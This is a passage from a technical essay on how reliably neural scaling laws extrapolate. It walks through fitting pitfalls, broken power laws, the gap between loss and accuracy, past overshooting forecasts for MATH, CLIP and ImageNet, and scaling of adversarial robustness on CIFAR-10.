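Many exponents fit the data because the exponent and the floor can compensate for each other. A steeper exponent makes the error fall faster, and a higher floor slows the fall. In the running example, the power law drawn through the two scores has an exponent of −0.076 with no floor and −0.111 with a 6% floor. Small irregularities in the measurements can decide which combination fits best. The steeper exponent in the Google experiment goes with a higher floor, so the network's error probably levelled off sooner than the best-fitting curve predicted.

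The Google researchers also proposed a new formula:

(E − E∞) / (E₀ − E)^α = β × x^c

Here E is the error, x the amount of training, E₀ the error of random guessing and E∞ the irreducible error. The researcher fits α, β, c and E∞. If α is zero, the denominator is 1 and the formula is an ordinary power law with a floor at E∞. If α is positive, the curve can start flat, because the denominator is close to zero when E is close to E₀. As the model improves, the denominator changes less and the curve approaches a power law. Points from the early, flat part of the curve therefore distort the fitted exponent less than they would in an ordinary power-law fit.

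This formula gave better predictions than three older ones on more than 70% of 72 image tasks. The tasks combined six networks, four datasets and 5, 10 or 25 labelled pictures per category. However, the tests extrapolated only the amount of training, not the size of the network, and they extended only to twice the training used in the fit, which is half a quadrupling on a log scale. Larger networks in the same family had steeper exponents, so a law fitted at one size would not have described the next size.

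A fit can also match every measured point without showing how much of the gain came from size. Suppose a developer always uses 20 training tokens per parameter, and the exponents for size and data are equal, as they are for the constants in the previous section. The two terms then combine:

A/N^α + B/(20N)^α = (A + B/20^α) / N^α

The training runs determine only the sum in brackets. With the earlier constants, this sum is about 1,038, of which 521 comes from size and 517 from data. A fit with 1,000 from size and 38 from data would match all the runs equally well. But the two fits give different predictions if the developer enlarges the model without adding data. For a model with 400 million parameters trained on 8 billion tokens, the first fit predicts that quadrupling the parameters will lower the loss by 0.19, and the second predicts 0.36.

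Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, showed that fits from only one or a few fixed ratios of tokens to parameters have this weakness whenever the exponents are nearly equal, as they often are. The same applies to a family of image models if its developers trained the larger ones on more images.

Standard confidence intervals don't solve these problems because they assume that the formula is correct. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, found that these intervals contain the true loss less often than they should once a forecast goes beyond the computing budgets used in the fit.

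### Power laws with breaks

All the formulas so far describe a curve that keeps falling towards a limit. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, pointed out that some real curves behave differently. Error can rise for a while as a model grows and then fall again, a pattern called double descent, or it can stay almost flat and then drop quickly. They borrowed a formula from astrophysics that joins several power laws smoothly. With one break, it is

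y = a + b × x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

where y is the error or loss and x is the quantity being scaled. When x is far below d, the last factor is close to 1, and the curve is a power law with exponent −c₀ above the limit a. When x is far above d, the last factor is close to (x/d)^(−c₁), so the exponent becomes −(c₀ + c₁). The break is therefore at d, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further break adds another factor of the same form and three more constants.

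The broken power law predicted best on 69.4% of the 72 image tasks from the Google study, and the Google formula came second with 13.9%. On ImageNet with ten labelled pictures per category, the broken power law's typical relative error for the 110-million-parameter transformer was 0.6%, compared with 1.4% for the Google formula and 4.6% for a plain power law. It did worse on some other tasks. For one network on Caltech101, a small collection of object pictures, its relative error was about 20%, compared with about 14% for a plain power law.

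Caballero and colleagues also tested extrapolation in parameter count, using published results for the eight sizes of the language model GPT-3. They fitted seven sizes, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, and predicted the score of the largest, with 175 billion. The fitted sizes span 3.4 quadruplings and the prediction extends 1.9 beyond them, so the ratio of projected to observed range is about 0.6. The predictions they show are accurate, but they chose tasks on which scores varied little between training runs. On many other tasks, seven sizes were not enough. They found that random variation between runs is generally larger when scaling parameters than when scaling training data.

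The formula has six constants even with one break, so the two measurements in the running example could not determine them. More measurements help only if they include the break or come close to it. Caballero and colleagues examined this limit by training small transformers to add four-digit numbers. Error fell slowly at first, then much faster once the training set passed about 415 examples. They could predict the fast part only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, even though they averaged each point over more than a thousand runs.

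They repeated the exercise on simulated data with no noise and still needed points up to 415, right at the break. Before a sufficiently sharp break, the curve is almost identical to one with no break, so the measurements contain no sign of the break. Caballero and colleagues concluded that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) describes extrapolations from their formula and the one in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision* as inherently uncertain, despite the formulas' reasonable record.

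The trend in the image forecast could break at some size above 400 million parameters, with error starting to fall faster or nearly ceasing to fall. The scores of 80% and 82% would be the same in both cases.

### Smooth loss and uneven accuracy

The forecasts that extrapolated furthest predicted loss, but human-level recognition is a question of accuracy. Loss depends on the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, so even a small increase in that probability lowers it. Accuracy changes only when the correct answer becomes, or stops being, the one the model rates most probable.

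Suppose a model assigns a probability of 10% to a picture's correct label and 60% to a wrong one. A larger model raises the correct label to 40% and lowers the wrong one to 50%. The loss on this picture falls from 2.30 to 0.92, but the answer is still wrong. A small further improvement would make it right. If the answers for many pictures become right at about the same model size, accuracy stays flat and then rises suddenly.

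Accuracy can fall while loss improves. For example, with two pictures and two possible labels, a small model might give the correct label a probability of 51% on both pictures. It gets both right, with an average loss of 0.67. A larger model might give the correct label 99% on one picture and 45% on the other. Its average loss is lower, at 0.40, but it gets the second picture wrong.

Researchers disagree about how often this causes trouble in practice. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study that had related accuracy to loss. Accuracy improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, it fell as the models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear curve, or had no trend.

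The pattern also depended on the experiment. Scores on one test of common-sense questions rose and fell in one set of models but followed a clean trend in another. The two sets of experiments used the same training text but differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if accuracy was close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This standard is strict enough to exclude a smooth S-shaped curve, and they chose it because such a curve is hard to extrapolate from its early part. They acknowledged that better techniques might make more tasks predictable.

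Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, challenged the claim that such forecasts are unreliable. At Apple, they trained language models with up to 17 billion parameters and predicted accuracy directly from computation C, without using loss as an intermediate step:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. The formula can produce an S-shaped curve with only two constants. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it to a 2,000-fold range of computation and predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a broken power law, and each formula was better on six benchmarks.

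These results conflict less than they appear to. Krajewski and colleagues used one training method and a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, and left out of the fit any model scoring within 5 points of guessing. They projected only one quadrupling for every four they observed. Lourie and colleagues included tasks on which many of the models had barely begun to improve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) similarly describes task accuracy as generally much noisier than loss, but often predictable from computation under controlled conditions.

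The formula assumes that accuracy approaches 100% as computation grows, so forecasts of human-level performance based on it ignore the limit that wrong labels place on measured accuracy. In an appendix, Krajewski and colleagues offer a version with a lower ceiling.

A later study, *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026), tested the standard approach over longer extrapolations, using the Delphi models. The forecast of the largest Delphi model's loss had been off by only 0.2%, but its accuracy was harder to predict. The model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary accuracy law fitted to models with up to a thousandth of its computation gave a forecast 13 points too low. When the fit included models with up to a tenth of its computation, the forecast was still 12 points too low. Most of the smaller models had scored close to zero, so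 their accuracy showed almost no trend to fit.

van Adrichem and colleagues found a way around the flat start by making the problems easier. They gave the models part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence the choice of each word, and varied the amount of help. Small models then scored well above zero. More help raised accuracy in much the same way as more computation did, so one formula could describe both. The researchers fitted it to the small models at every level of help, then used it to predict the large model's accuracy with none. The forecast for GSM8K was within 3 points, again from models with at most a thousandth of the computation. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method lowered the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

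*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also improves on simple formulas by using a neural network, trained on the records of other models, to predict how accuracy will develop. It reports an average error of 1.99% across 66 tasks, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped laws.

Loss is a useful guide to a model's abilities when the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies on evidence that models trained on the same data have about equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if their sizes and designs differ. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that when the data vary, models with nearly identical loss can perform quite differently on a task. So a forecaster who expects the training pictures to change as models grow can't treat a prediction of loss as a prediction of accuracy.

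OpenAI had similar mixed results with GPT-4. It used models with at most a thousandth of the computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems, and the predictions were mostly accurate. But it had left out the 15 hardest problems, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. On another task, which asks whether a decision was sensible given what was known at the time, larger models had been doing worse, but GPT-4 did better. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted the wrong direction.

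### Distances covered so far

The table lists the main forecasts in order of their ratio. The quadruplings are of parameters, training data or computation, whichever the researchers varied.

| Forecast | Predicted quantity | Observed | Projected | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues, 12 language benchmarks | Accuracy | 5.5 (computation) | 1.4 | 0.25 | Off by 2.0 points on average |
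| Delphi on GSM8K, ordinary law | Accuracy | 5.9 (computation) | 1.7 | 0.3 | 12 points too low |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues, ImageNet | Error | 4 (parameters) | 2 | 0.5 | Relative error of 4.5% |
| *Small-Scale Experiments* | Loss | 1.5 (parameters) | 1.5 | 1 | Accurate |
| Delphi, registered forecast | Loss | 3.4 (computation) | 4.1 | 1.2 | Within 0.2% |
| Baidu's 2019 projection for images | Error | 2.5 (data) | 3.5 | 1.4 | Later models of that size had about twice the projected error |
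| Delphi on GSM8K with hints | Accuracy | 2.5 (computation) | 5 | 2 | Within 3 points |
| Running example | Accuracy | 1 (parameters) | 6.5 | 6.5 | – |

Loss has been predictable at ratios slightly above 1 when developers used the same methods throughout and tuned the small models well. Accuracy has been less consistently predictable. An ordinary law failed on GSM8K at a ratio of 0.3 because most of the fitted models scored near zero, while the law with hints succeeded at a ratio of 2. Successful forecasts are probably more likely to be published than failed ones, so the table may be too favourable.

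Forecasting is difficult for a model that already recognises 82% of pictures because its accuracy ceiling is unknown. The flat start that spoiled the GSM8K forecast is not a problem at that accuracy. The successful language forecasts offer little guidance about the ceiling, because the largest Delphi model scored only 25.9%, far below any ceiling.

None of the roughly accurate forecasts in the table had a ratio anywhere near 6.5. To bring the running example down to a ratio of 1, the forecaster would need measurements covering 6.5 quadruplings below the present 400-million-parameter model, starting with a network of about 49,000 parameters. A network that small would probably score so badly on ImageNet that its result would add little to the fit. Matching the ratio of 0.5 from Rosenfeld and colleagues would take 13 quadruplings, starting with a network of about six parameters, which is too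 few to score 1,000 categories separately.

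## Estimates overtaken by better methods

In March 2021, researchers estimated that a language model would need about 10^35 parameters to solve 40% of a set of competition mathematics problems. In June 2022, a model with 62.5 billion parameters solved 43%. The estimate assumed that methods would stay the same, which is also the fifth premise of the running example. Two image recognition estimates from the same period made the same assumption, with less dramatic outcomes.

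### 10^35 parameters for competition mathematics

The mathematics estimate comes from *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021). Its benchmark, MATH, has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of them for testing. A program checks whether a model's final answer matches the correct one.

For a rough human comparison, the researchers gave 20 of the test problems to six university students, who had an hour and did the calculations by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8 of them, or 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18. The 40% target matches one person's score on 20 problems, and that score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

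The researchers trained four sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on a large set of mathematics exercises and then on MATH's training problems. The models with 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5 billion parameters solved 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9% of the test problems, respectively.

We can reproduce the estimate from the smallest and largest models, using the formula for a fixed gain per quadrupling. The two models differ in size by a factor of 15, or 1.95 quadruplings, and in accuracy by 1.5 points, so the gain is 0.77 points per quadrupling. Going from 6.9% to 40% requires a gain of 33.1 points, or 43 quadruplings. Starting from 1.5 billion parameters, that gives 1.3 × 10^35 parameters.

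The projected range is 22 times the observed range, compared with 6.5 times in the running example. The measured gain of 1.5 points is also noisy, with a standard error of about 0.5 points on 5,000 test problems if the errors in the two scores are independent. This gives a 95% interval of 10^25 to 10^79 parameters for the required size. Raising the target to the medallist's 90% moves the central estimate to about 10^74.

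Nobody could build a model anywhere in that range, so the noise did not affect the researchers' practical conclusion. They wrote that relying on larger models alone would be impractical if the trend continued, and that progress would probably need new algorithms.

### How a model of ordinary size passed 40%

The model that passed the target was Minerva, which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) described in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*. They took three sizes of PaLM, Google's general language model, and trained them further on mathematics. The version with 62.5 billion parameters solved 27.6% of the problems with one answer each, and 43.4% when the researchers took the most common of 256 answers. The largest version, with 540 billion parameters, solved 33.6% with one answer and 50.3% with the most common of 64.

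The training data made the largest difference. The researchers collected 38.5 billion tokens from scientific papers and from web pages containing mathematics, and kept the formulas intact when they cleaned the pages. Further training on this data raised the 540-billion-parameter model's score from 8.8% to 33.6%. The smallest Minerva, with 8.6 billion parameters, scored 14.1%, well above a PaLM model more than 60 times its size.

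Hendrycks and colleagues had already seen signs that training data could substitute for model size. Their smallest GPT-2, trained on the mathematics exercises, scored slightly higher than a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 trained without them. They said the exercises had the same effect as increasing the number of parameters about 130-fold.

Minerva, which passed the target in 2022, also wrote out its reasoning before answering. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this in 2021 with their largest GPT-2, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that an early mistake in a solution led the model to make more, and thought the technique might help once models wrote more reliably.

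Voting works because a problem usually has many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so wrong answers tend to differ while correct ones match. It added 16.7 points to the largest model's score without adding parameters, although the model had to attempt each problem 64 times. More recent scaling laws for MATH account for repeated attempts. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), which counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, includes a formula whose constants vary with the number of attempts.

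The table uses the same straight-line calculation for each method. The GPT-3 models in the second row were given eight solved problems in the prompt and no further training.

| Method | Smaller model | Larger model | Gain per quadrupling (points) | Parameters for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with mathematics exercises | 0.1 billion: 5.4% | 1.5 billion: 6.9% | 0.77 | 1.3 × 10^35 |
| GPT-3 with examples in the prompt | 13 billion: 3.0% | 175 billion: 5.2% | 1.2 | 1.3 × 10^29 |
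| PaLM | 62.5 billion: 4.4% | 540 billion: 8.8% | 2.8 | 2.4 × 10^18 |
| Minerva, one answer | 62.5 billion: 27.6% | 540 billion: 33.6% | 3.9 | 5.4 × 10^12 |
| Minerva, voting | 8.6 billion: 25.4% | 62.5 billion: 43.4% | 12.6 | 4.3 × 10^10 |

The required size falls by more than 24 orders of magnitude from the first row to the last. The GPT-2 line is so flat that any sizeable improvement in accuracy converts into an enormous number of parameters. Ten extra points, from whatever source, would count as 13 quadruplings of size, or a 70-million-fold increase. It would therefore be misleading to say that methods became 10^24 times more efficient.

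Lewkowycz and colleagues read a sample of solutions from the 62.5-billion-parameter model and estimated that 8% of those with the right answer had reached it by faulty or incomplete reasoning. They also checked for memorisation. None of the 100 problems on which the model's answers agreed most strongly appeared in the parts of the training data they searched, and changing the wording or numbers of 20 others did not consistently lower accuracy. Neither faulty reasoning nor memorisation seems common enough to explain the jump from 6.9%.

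Later models needed far fewer parameters. *MathScale* (2024) describes training Mistral 7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on computer-generated mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose from 10.1% to 35.2%, slightly above the largest Minerva's score when giving one answer per problem. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model had solved 97.3% of a 500-problem subset of the test. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters, trained on R1's written-out solutions, solved 83.9%. The largest GPT-2 in the 2021 experiment, which was the same size, scored 6.9% on the full test. Leading models now score so high that the benchmark barely distinguishes them.

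### A thousand times more computation for CLIP

The second estimate concerns computation instead of parameters. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model with two networks. One converts a picture into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a piece of text. During training, CLIP learns to match each picture in a large batch with its own caption.

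CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for every category and choosing the closest match. Researchers call its accuracy zero-shot because the model has not trained on the benchmark's labelled pictures. CLIP reached 76.2% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, the same as the original ResNet-50, which had trained on all 1.28 million labelled examples. Its top-5 accuracy was 95%, about equal to the better human annotator's.

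CLIP was still well behind the best systems trained on each benchmark's own labels. Radford and colleagues estimated that zero-shot CLIP would need "around a 1000x increase in compute" to reach the best overall performance. They called this infeasible on the hardware of the time and said more research into efficiency was needed. The estimate was for overall performance on many datasets, so ImageNet accuracy alone isn't enough to judge whether it was right.

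The estimate appears to rest on a trend through five versions of CLIP. Their average error on 39 tests fell as a power law over a 44-fold range of computation, though results on single tests were much less regular. The observed 44-fold range is 2.7 quadruplings and the projected thousandfold increase is 5.0, about 1.8 times as many.

The same experiments show how much a change of method could save. The team first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. A simpler system that ignored word order learned to recognise ImageNet's categories three times as efficiently, and switching to the matching task made learning another four times as efficient, for a combined factor of 12. Replacing the ResNet in the picture network with a transformer gave roughly another threefold saving, but the five models in the fitted trend were all ResNets. Wording the category descriptions better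 and averaging over several versions added almost 5 points on average, about as much as quadrupling the computation.

### How far BASIC closed the gap

Later in 2021, Google researchers raised zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet to 85.7% with a model called BASIC, described in *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (Pham, Dai and colleagues, 2021). BASIC's published settings allow a rough comparison of its computation with CLIP's.

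The largest BASIC model uses about eight times as much computation per example as CLIP. It processed 33 billion picture-caption pairs (500,000 batches of 65,536), about 2.6 times CLIP's 12.8 billion, so this stage took about 20 times CLIP's computation. Its picture network had already processed 20 billion labelled pictures, and including them raises the estimate to about 33 times. Both estimates are rough, partly because different stages of training updated different parts of the model.

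BASIC therefore gained 9.5 points on ImageNet with about a thirtieth to a fiftieth of the projected increase in computation. It remained 5 points below the best supervised result of the time, 90.88%. Chen and colleagues later raised BASIC's zero-shot accuracy to 88.3%, without adding parameters, by using an optimiser they had found by computer search. Radford and colleagues had given 88.4% as the supervised record in early 2021, so by 2023 a zero-shot model had almost reached CLIP's target on this one benchmark.

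BASIC did worse than CLIP on some other benchmarks. It scored 40.3% on handwritten digits, compared with 88.3% for CLIP, and also trailed on satellite pictures and slides of lymph-node tissue. Pham and colleagues explained that their training data contained few digits or tissue slides, and that the category names for the satellite pictures were not descriptive enough. A simple statistical classifier working directly on the pixels beats even CLIP on the digits, so extra computation may never close that gap if the training pictures contain few digits.

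BASIC is also an imperfect test of the fifth premise, because only part of its improvement over CLIP came from scale. Much of it did, as BASIC had more parameters and 16 times as many captioned pictures. But BASIC also used a newer network design and learned from labelled pictures in Google's JFT collection, which had grown to 5 billion pictures by then, whereas CLIP learned only from captions. Adding the labelled pictures to the captioned ones raised the accuracy of two smaller BASIC models by 5.3 and 5.8 points.

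Increasing the batch size from 4,096 to 32,768 pairs, with the number of training examples held constant, also raised the middle-sized model's accuracy from 64.8% to 70.1%. A larger batch makes the matching task harder because the model must pick each picture's caption from a larger set. A forecast based only on model size would have left out this gain.

### A hundred billion dollars for 5% error

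The third estimate used the published record of many research groups. Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, collected 1,058 papers and compared the accuracy of models with the computation they used. For ImageNet, they fitted a power law in which computation C rises as error E falls:

C ∝ (1/E)^α

The estimate of the exponent α based on the computation for a single pass through the network was about 9, with a 95% interval from 7 to 13.9. The estimate based on the total capacity of the training hardware was about 14. Halving the error takes 512 times as much computation if the exponent is 9, and over 16,000 times as much if it is 14.

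The estimate started from an error of 11.5%. Reaching 5% was projected to require 100,000 times more computation, for a total of 10^19 billion operations and a training cost of about $100 billion. That factor is consistent with the second exponent, 14, since error has to fall by a factor of 2.3 and 2.3^14 is about 116,000. The first exponent, 9, gives a factor of only 1,800, which would raise the same starting cost of about $1 million to around $2 billion.

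The shape of the curve mattered even more. An exponential curve fitted the data about as well as the power law, but it implied that reaching 5% error would take 10^27 billion operations and cost $10^19. For 1% error, the estimate was 10^28 billion operations with the power law and 10^120 billion with the exponential. Neither curve included a minimum error rate to account for wrong labels.

A year later, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) presented the projection to a wider audience in *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*. They also projected that, at the recent pace, the best systems would reach 5% error by 2025, and that training one would produce as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month. They did not expect anyone to do this, and argued that such a burden would lead researchers either to find more efficient methods or to stop working on the problem.

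The predicted date was wrong, since the lowest published top-1 error is still the 7.6% reached in 2023. The cost estimate remains untested because no one has spent $100 billion on an ImageNet model.

The fit can be checked at a higher error. After further training on ImageNet's own labels, BASIC's image network reached 9.0% error. With an exponent of 14, going from 11.5% to 9.0% should take about 30 times as much computation, or roughly 3 × 10^15 billion operations in total. BASIC's published settings imply about 10^14 billion operations, close to the starting value in the 2020 projection.

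The two counts are not fully comparable, because Thompson and colleagues measured what the hardware could have done at its rated speed, and real training never uses all of that capacity. A comparable figure for BASIC might be several times higher, but would probably still be below the projection. If so, better methods and data had made the curve too pessimistic within two years, even though the 5% target remained unmet.

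### How quickly methods improve

Researchers have tried to measure this improvement directly by comparing how much computation older and newer methods need to reach the same accuracy. In *AI and Efficiency*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) used the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. By 2019, reaching that accuracy took 44 times less computation, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

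Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to their ImageNet fit and found that three years of better methods were worth about ten times more computation, which means the computation needed for a given accuracy halved every 10.8 months. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives an overall halving time of nine months, with a 95% interval from 4 to 25 months.

The table shows how long improvements at these rates would take to substitute for two increases in computation. The first is the 8,192-fold increase in the running example, assuming the number of training pictures stays the same and computation grows in proportion to parameters. The second is the 100,000-fold increase that Thompson and colleagues projected.

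| Estimate | Computation halves every | Time to save a factor of 8,192 | Time to save a factor of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 16 months | 17 years | 22 years |
| Thompson and colleagues | 10.8 months | 12 years | 15 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 9 months | 10 years | 12 years |

Developers also use more computation every year, which would shorten the wait further. But these rates describe accuracies that models had already reached, and reaching an old accuracy with less computation is usually easier than reaching a new one. Thompson and colleagues warned that efficiency gains may do less to improve the best results. They also noted that finding better methods may itself take more computation. Since ImageNet's record has stalled, a steady rate of progress may no longer apply to it.

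Average rates of improvement would also have been badly wrong for MATH. A halving every nine months gives a reduction of only about a factor of 3 over the 15 months between the estimate and Minerva. The ImageNet averages come from a field that had worked on one well-understood task for years, so they are little guide to a new benchmark that models have barely begun to learn.

### Whether the estimates were wrong

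Hendrycks and colleagues qualified their estimate with "if trends continue", and the other two groups also said that more efficient methods would be needed. Such estimates cover only how large a model or how much computation the existing method would need. Minerva used a different method, so its success does not refute an estimate of this kind for GPT-2.

PaLM provides some evidence for the estimate. Extending the GPT-2 trend to 540 billion parameters gives a predicted accuracy of 10.2% on MATH, and PaLM scored 8.8% at that size before its extra mathematics training. The comparison is imperfect because the GPT-2 models had trained on mathematics exercises, while PaLM had only four solved examples in its prompt. Even so, PaLM was 360 times larger than the largest GPT-2 model and still scored far below 40%, as Hendrycks and colleagues had expected.

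The figure of 10^35 parameters has much less support than the conclusion that the required model would be too large to build. PaLM gained 2.8 points per quadrupling in size between its two larger models, more than three times the GPT-2 rate, so accuracy was rising faster at larger sizes. A straight line through the PaLM scores reaches 40% at about 10^18 parameters, which is still far too large to build but is 17 orders of magnitude below the original estimate.

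It is also debatable whether Minerva bore out the prediction by Hendrycks and colleagues that progress would need new algorithms. Minerva was a bigger transformer whose basic design had hardly changed, though it was trained on new data and used voting, a recent technique. The prediction can be called right if data and prompting count as part of the method, but a reader who took it to mean that transformers were unsuited to mathematics would have been wrong.

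Thompson and colleagues addressed this objection, answering "Yes and no" to whether it was reasonable to extrapolate so far. They thought the extrapolation was unreasonable as a prediction of what researchers would do, but useful as a measure of how much more efficient methods would have to become. On that reading, the factor of 100,000 is a goal for the combined improvement in algorithms and hardware.

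If a method would need an impossibly large model to reach human-level accuracy, machines are far from the skill only if nobody finds a better method in the meantime. A very small gain per quadrupling of model size is poor evidence that nobody will. On MATH, the gain was small partly because the models had seen little mathematical writing and could not yet reason reliably in several steps. Researchers could fix both problems at ordinary model sizes.

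## Recognition of adversarially altered images

On MATH, accuracy rose only slightly with each quadrupling of model size, but new methods brought larger gains within 15 months. Progress has been much slower on recognizing test images with small alterations chosen to mislead the model. Larger models, more data and better methods have all helped, but models are still well behind people.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

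An adversarially altered image is a picture that someone has changed, within a small limit, so that a model mislabels it. Researchers try to set the limit low enough that a person would still see the same object. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every alteration within the limit.

Nobody can try every alteration, so researchers use AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks. These attacks can miss alterations that would fool a model, so a measured score can be too high but not too low. One model on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, scores 75.28% on AutoAttack, but a further test lowered its score to 73.10%.

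Most of this research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 pictures that measure 32×32 pixels and show ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and trucks. An alteration may usually change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary accuracy on this benchmark had reached 99.37% by 2019, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Robust accuracy is far lower. One ordinary network in RobustBench labels 94.78% of the unaltered pictures correctly but has a robust accuracy of zero.

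The main remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered pictures. It raised the best robust accuracy to 44% in 2018, 66% in 2020 and 71% in 2023. Scores on ImageNet are lower, even with a limit on alterations of 4 instead of 8. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reports 56.4% robust accuracy for its best network, which labels 76.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly.

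Size helps much more with alterations that don't target a particular model. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many networks on pictures with random noise, geometric masks and other changes. The share of alterations that fooled a network fell by 13.39 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, or about 8 points per quadrupling.

### A power law with an exponent of 0.01

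In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) asked how far computation alone could raise robust accuracy. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, using more than 10,000 hours of GPU time. All were WideResNets, a wider version of the ResNet, with 36 to 266 million parameters. The runs also differed in length, loss function and the strength of the alterations used in training. Some runs added a million computer-generated images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 real training images.

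The runs covered about two orders of magnitude of computation. The researchers divided this range into 19 bins, took the best network in each, and fitted a power law to accuracy in percent, where C is computation:

accuracy = 50.86 × C^0.01

Quadrupling the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.014. At 60.14%, the best score in the experiment, that adds about 0.8 percentage points. Reaching 70% would take about 4 million times as much computation, and 90% about 3 × 10^17 times as much.

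These factors are very uncertain because the published exponent has only one significant digit. The factor for 90% would be about 5 × 10^11 if the unrounded exponent were 0.015, and about 10^35 if it were 0.005.

Debenedetti and colleagues found that electricity use and carbon emissions grow almost in proportion to computation, with an exponent of 0.95. They did not estimate the cost of reaching any particular accuracy, but at that rate the 4-million-fold increase in computation for 70% accuracy would take nearly 2 million times as much electricity. They concluded that extra computation improves accuracy less in adversarial training than in ordinary training, for which other researchers had found much higher rates of improvement.

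The law fitted by Debenedetti and colleagues describes their own networks better than it describes the field. Other groups had already reached 71% accuracy, using 50 million synthetic pictures instead of one million. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce an earlier result of 63.58%, they reached only 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. They found that accuracy grew faster with computation when they added the synthetic pictures, so a shortage of data probably explains part of the small exponent.

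### Adding data and its quality to the law

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, varied the data much more widely. At Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, they trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic pictures. The pictures came from seven versions of image generators that differed in quality. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures. A lower FID is better, and zero means the statistics are identical.

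Their main formula extends the two-variable law for language models:

L = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E

L is a loss that combines performance on altered and unaltered pictures, N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. B and E depend on data quality:

B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28)
E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16

Better synthetic images lower the irreducible loss, E. E is 0.56 with the best generator (FID 1.65) and would be 0.48 with perfect synthetic images.

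A straight line converts loss to robust accuracy in percent:

accuracy = 125.75 − 74.96 × L

The accuracy limit is therefore about 84% with images from the best generator and about 90% with perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues emphasise the higher limit, but nobody had the perfect images it assumes.

The estimated limit also depends on the choice of formula. A second version, in which poor data can do harm sooner as the dataset grows, gives a limit of about 87% with perfect pictures. The researchers also fitted a plain power law with no floor. For a training run of 10^25 operations with one of the best generators, it predicts a loss equivalent to 88% accuracy, compared with 80% and 79% for the two formulas with floors.

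All three fits suggested that an earlier leading network, with 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%, was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more pictures, and it scored 71.59%. A forecaster who looked only at size would calculate a negative gain per quadrupling from these two networks, as from Chinchilla and Gopher. With more computation, Bartoldson and colleagues then set a record of 73.71%, using 366 million parameters and 500 million training examples, drawn from 300 million distinct synthetic pictures and CIFAR-10's own.

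### The gain per quadrupling along the curve

The table applies the main formula to the best generator's pictures. Each row has four times the parameters and four times the training pictures of the row above, and the fourth row matches the size of the record network. The accuracies are from a test that takes less compute than AutoAttack and gives scores about a point higher.

| Parameters | Training pictures | Predicted robust accuracy | Gain from this quadrupling |
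|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 million | 7.8 million | 57.1% | |
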